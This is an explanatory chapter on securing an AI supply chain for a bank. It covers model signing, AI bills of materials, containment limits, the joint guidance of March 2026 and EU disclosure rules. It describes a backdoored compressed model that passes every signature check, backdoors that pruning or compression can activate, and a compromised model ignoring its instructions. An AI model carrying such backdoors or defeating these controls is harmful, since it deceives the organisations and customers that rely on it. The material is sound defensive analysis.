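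A hash is less useful if an attacker can replace it too. Someone who takes over a publisher's page on a hub could upload a malicious model and post its hash beside it. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. If M is the model's files and H is the hash function, then

signature = Sign(private key, H(M))

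and anyone can run

Verify(public key, H(M), signature)

to find out whether the signature fits the files. Without the private key, an attacker can't make a signature that fits the malicious ones.

The bank still has to know which public key really belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to protect its private key for years. A free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, avoids much of this trouble. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version in April 2025. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, explain how it works with Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software:

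1. The tool hashes all the files in the model's folder in a fixed order. It cuts large files into pieces, hashes the pieces, and then hashes the list of results.
2. The publisher logs in to an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft to prove who it is.
3. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and typically expires within minutes.
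4. The publisher signs the model's hash with the private key, which it never needs again.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log that only allows additions.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry along with the model.
7. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and check it against all three.

This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. Someone who breaks into the publisher's account could still sign a malicious model, but the signature would appear in the log, where the publisher could notice it only if they monitor the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues took the idea from a similar log for website certificates, which was created after the 2011 hack of a company that issued them.

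Signing is fast enough to be practical, even for very large models. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 30 GB folder for a Llama model with eight billion weights took 1.5 seconds. The largest Llama model, at 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing.

Few publishers have signed their models so far. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its older signing system. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that customers have to set up the signature check themselves when their servers download a model. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a hub, chooses it for an application or builds another model from it. Programmers seem far from doing this, judging by the loading code that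 Nguyen and colleagues studied.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches the model. The bank would have to sign its finished assistant itself and keep the developer's signature as a record of what it started from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that everyone who contributes to a model needs a separate way to vouch for their own part.

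For API calls, signing is much less developed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google's cloud service have a signing method for tool calls. The method lets the provider confirm that nobody has altered the signed material, but it doesn't let an outsider verify which model produced a call.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose a developer trains an honest open-weight model and signs it. A volunteer downloads the model, compresses it so that it runs on cheaper machines, and plants a backdoor in the compressed copy. The volunteer then signs the copy and uploads it. The bank downloads this version and checks everything it can:

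| Check | Result | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| The file's hash matches the signed hash | Pass | Nobody has changed the file since the volunteer signed it |
| The signature fits the certificate | Pass | Someone with control of the volunteer's account signed it |
| The public log contains the signature | Pass | The volunteer and everyone else can see that it exists |

All three results are correct, but the model still has a backdoor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes this problem. The developer's signature covers the original weights and the volunteer's covers the compressed copy, but neither shows that the copy is faithful to the original. The volunteer's signature is still useful once somebody finds the backdoor, because it identifies an account whose other uploads the bank should distrust.

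The bank could verify the copy by compressing the original itself and comparing hashes, but it would need the volunteer's exact settings. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed. The missing item was always the build environment, meaning the processor, the compiler (which turns the conversion program into machine code) and the compiler's settings. These can affect how the program rounds numbers, which changes the finished file. The GGUF format has no field for this information.

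Better record-keeping could solve much of the problem. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. When they supplied two details that the publishers had left out, they reproduced seven files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality, although it isn't the default. For comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can be rebuilt exactly in its tests.

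Recreating the file doesn't help if the original weights already contain a backdoor, because an accurate conversion copies the backdoor too. The bank could rule that out by the same method only if it repeated the original training, which it couldn't afford even if the developer shared the data. Cryptographers have designed ways for a developer to prove that it trained a model on particular data without revealing the data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that works at the scale of large models. They propose instead that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment to its training data, which would let it prove later whether a particular item was included. The bank could then check only for documents already known to be poisoned.

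### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (May 2026) extends the idea to AI systems. It has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

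A full entry for the model in the bank's support assistant would give its name, version, producer, licence and hash. It would also describe how the developer trained it and its lineage, meaning any earlier model it came from. The dataset entries would cover where the data came from and how people collected and labelled it. Two months later, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from many other countries, updated the basic list for all software. An AI system should meet both lists, though they are voluntary.

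The bank's hiring tool shows that a list can be correct and still reveal little. If the vendor calls another company's model, it doesn't have the weights, so under the G7 elements it should give the model's hash as "unknown". It may not know what the training data was either. The vendor can also leave out information it has. CISA asks whoever writes the list to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. A customer may treat the list as incomplete if it lacks essential details, but CISA's document gives the customer no power to obtain them.

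Fourth parties can disappear from view in several ways:

- CISA asks for components at every level, but lets the vendor link to its suppliers' own lists. If the bank can't open a supplier's list, it can't see any further.
- The lists describe what is in a system, not every company that could affect it. Mixpanel held data about OpenAI's customers but wasn't part of any model. The scanner Trivy was a tool for building LiteLLM, so a list of LiteLLM's components would probably have left it out.
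- Online software can change many times a day. CISA warns that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.
- Nobody at Vercel would have received a list for AI Office Suite, because an employee signed up for it without a purchase.

Existing records are also incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. About 73% of the bills included a licence, but only 39% named any dataset. Some of the gaps probably come from the tool, since certain fields were empty for every model. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true.

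A dishonest publisher can sign a false bill of materials. CISA points out that the signature confirms only that the list is the one its author wrote. The G7 group concedes that a list is not enough unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A list helps most after somebody discovers a bad component. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a bank with good lists could have searched them for the two malicious versions and found copies that had arrived inside other products.

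### Containment

Containment limits the damage that a model and its software can do, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. It has four main parts.

The bank can first open downloaded files on an isolated machine with no customer data, passwords or network connection. Malicious code in a pickle file might still run there, but it would have no access to sensitive data and no way to send data out. This test wouldn't reveal a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

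Narrow permissions matter once the model is in use. An assistant that answers questions about branch opening hours doesn't need to read customers' accounts. The software around the model needs narrow permissions too, because a malicious library can steal any data its program can read.

Each program should also have its own credentials. The LiteLLM attack succeeded because a scanner could read the publishing credentials. If the bank gives its summariser a separate API key, a thief can't use a stolen key elsewhere, and the bank can cancel it without stopping anything else.

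Finally, the bank needs a way to turn the model off. Closing the program may not be enough, because a thief can keep using stolen tokens until someone cancels them, as in the Drift case. The bank also needs a fallback, such as staff who can answer customers or read contracts. Without one, managers may hesitate to turn the model off when they only suspect an attack.

The best argument for containment is that it doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

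1. To find a backdoor, the bank needs to know something about the trigger, the bad behaviour or what a clean model looks like.
2. To limit refunds, it only needs control of the system that pays them.
3. The limit therefore works on any model, including one that the bank can't inspect.

If the payment system allows the assistant to refund at most c pounds a day, and the bank takes t days to notice a problem, then

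loss from refunds ≤ c × t

If the bank limits payments to £2,000 a day and takes 11 days to notice an attack, as long as Cloudflare took to learn of the Drift theft, it could lose at most £22,000, whatever backdoor the model has. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because a compromised model may ignore its instructions, as Haryati and Zychlinski's did.

The main objection is that useful agents need broad access. An assistant that can't open a customer's account can't resolve most complaints, and a coding agent has to run commands. People buy agents to work across their email, documents and calendars, so each restriction removes part of what they paid for. The bank could have a person approve every action, but that would take up much of the time the agent saves, and someone approving hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

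Containment does make an agent less useful, but it can remove much of the danger with a smaller loss of usefulness, because an agent rarely needs all its access at once. The bank's assistant could read only the account of the customer it is talking to, pay small refunds itself and send larger ones to staff. A coding agent can run commands on a machine that doesn't hold credentials for live systems.

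The objection is harder to answer when the model's job requires permission to take the harmful action. A fraud detector has to be able to approve payments, so a backdoored one that approves a payment from a stolen card is acting within its permissions. Limiting the size of payments would reduce the loss but also block larger payments from honest customers. Containment is also weaker for third-party software, because a customer can choose only from the permission settings the vendor offers. If the only setting is "Allow All", the safest option may be not to use the product.

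### The joint guidance of March 2026

In March 2026, cyber agencies from eight countries issued guidance that recommends checks of all four kinds. The table lists the main measures in NCSC New Zealand's version.

| Component | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data | Use reputable sources; test outside data on isolated systems before moving it to internal ones; check hashes and signatures; remove errors and suspicious content |
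| Models | Prefer formats that hold only weights; keep a register of approved versions; test before use and regularly afterwards; monitor inputs and outputs |
| Software | Verify and scan packages; keep a bill of materials; grant only the permissions each program needs; install security updates |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Require signed drivers and firmware; divide the network into separate parts; keep logs |
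| Third-party services | Examine the vendor's security and record; keep monitoring it; put security requirements in the contract |

The guidance also tells organisations to require bills of materials from suppliers and to prepare a plan for incidents in the AI supply chain. It doesn't rank the measures, and leaves each organisation to choose according to its own risks. The lack of a ranking is a serious gap for a small firm, because some measures are expensive. One is to train several models on different data and compare their answers, which the guidance says may be impractical when the risk is low.

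The guidance seems too optimistic in describing pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. Heavy pruning strengthened one of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues tested, and compression can activate other backdoors. The advice on isolation and narrow permissions is sounder, but it includes little about how much access to give an agent.

### What EU law requires suppliers to disclose

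Two European Union laws require some suppliers to disclose what is in their products. Both apply to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a model's provider must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limits, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. The provider can protect its trade secrets and doesn't have to list its own suppliers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

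These duties would help the bank with its summariser more than with its hiring tool. For the hiring tool, the documentation goes to the vendor that built the model into a system, and the vendor doesn't have to pass it on. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, though they must still publish the summary. The bank might therefore get very little information about the model behind its support assistant.

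A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. The bank's fine-tuning would fall far below this threshold, as would most malicious changes, including Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoor. Many people can therefore alter a model in turn and share it on a hub without having to document their changes.

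In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the dates for other parts of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including AI for employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but didn't change the timetable for general-purpose models. For AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, the vendor of the bank's hiring tool therefore doesn't have to provide the instructions that the Act requires for high-risk systems, which include information on the tool's accuracy and known risks. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 list could help companies meet some of the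 Act's duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. As CISA notes, the Act requires manufacturers to include a bill of materials in a product's technical documentation. That duty starts on 11 December 2027 under the Act's original timetable. The list must cover at least the product's direct components, so it can leave out the components those are built from. The manufacturer must show the list to the authorities on request but can choose whether to give it to customers.

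The Cyber Resilience Act does not yet fully apply, but since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, and to inform affected users. This could help a customer whose vendor has shipped a compromised library. The Act mostly doesn't cover software that runs only on a vendor's servers, unless a product needs that remote service to work.

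### What a contract can add

The bank has to use its contracts to ask for what the law leaves out. NCSC New Zealand recommends terms that restrict the use of the customer's data for training, give the customer a right to audit, require continuity of service and say who is responsible for each part of security. It also wants suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. Given the delay in the Mixpanel case, a fixed deadline would be better than a promise to report promptly.

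The bank could also ask the hiring tool's vendor to give notice before changing the model or adding a subprocessor, and to provide an updated bill of materials with each major release. The vendor would need similar promises from its own model provider, which a small vendor may not be able to get. The bank may have the same difficulty with the summariser if a large provider offers only standard terms.

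A contract with a vendor gives the bank a right to information and possibly to compensation. The bank gets neither when it downloads a model from a volunteer on a hub, because open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability. Even a contract doesn't establish that a model is safe, and a vendor can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.
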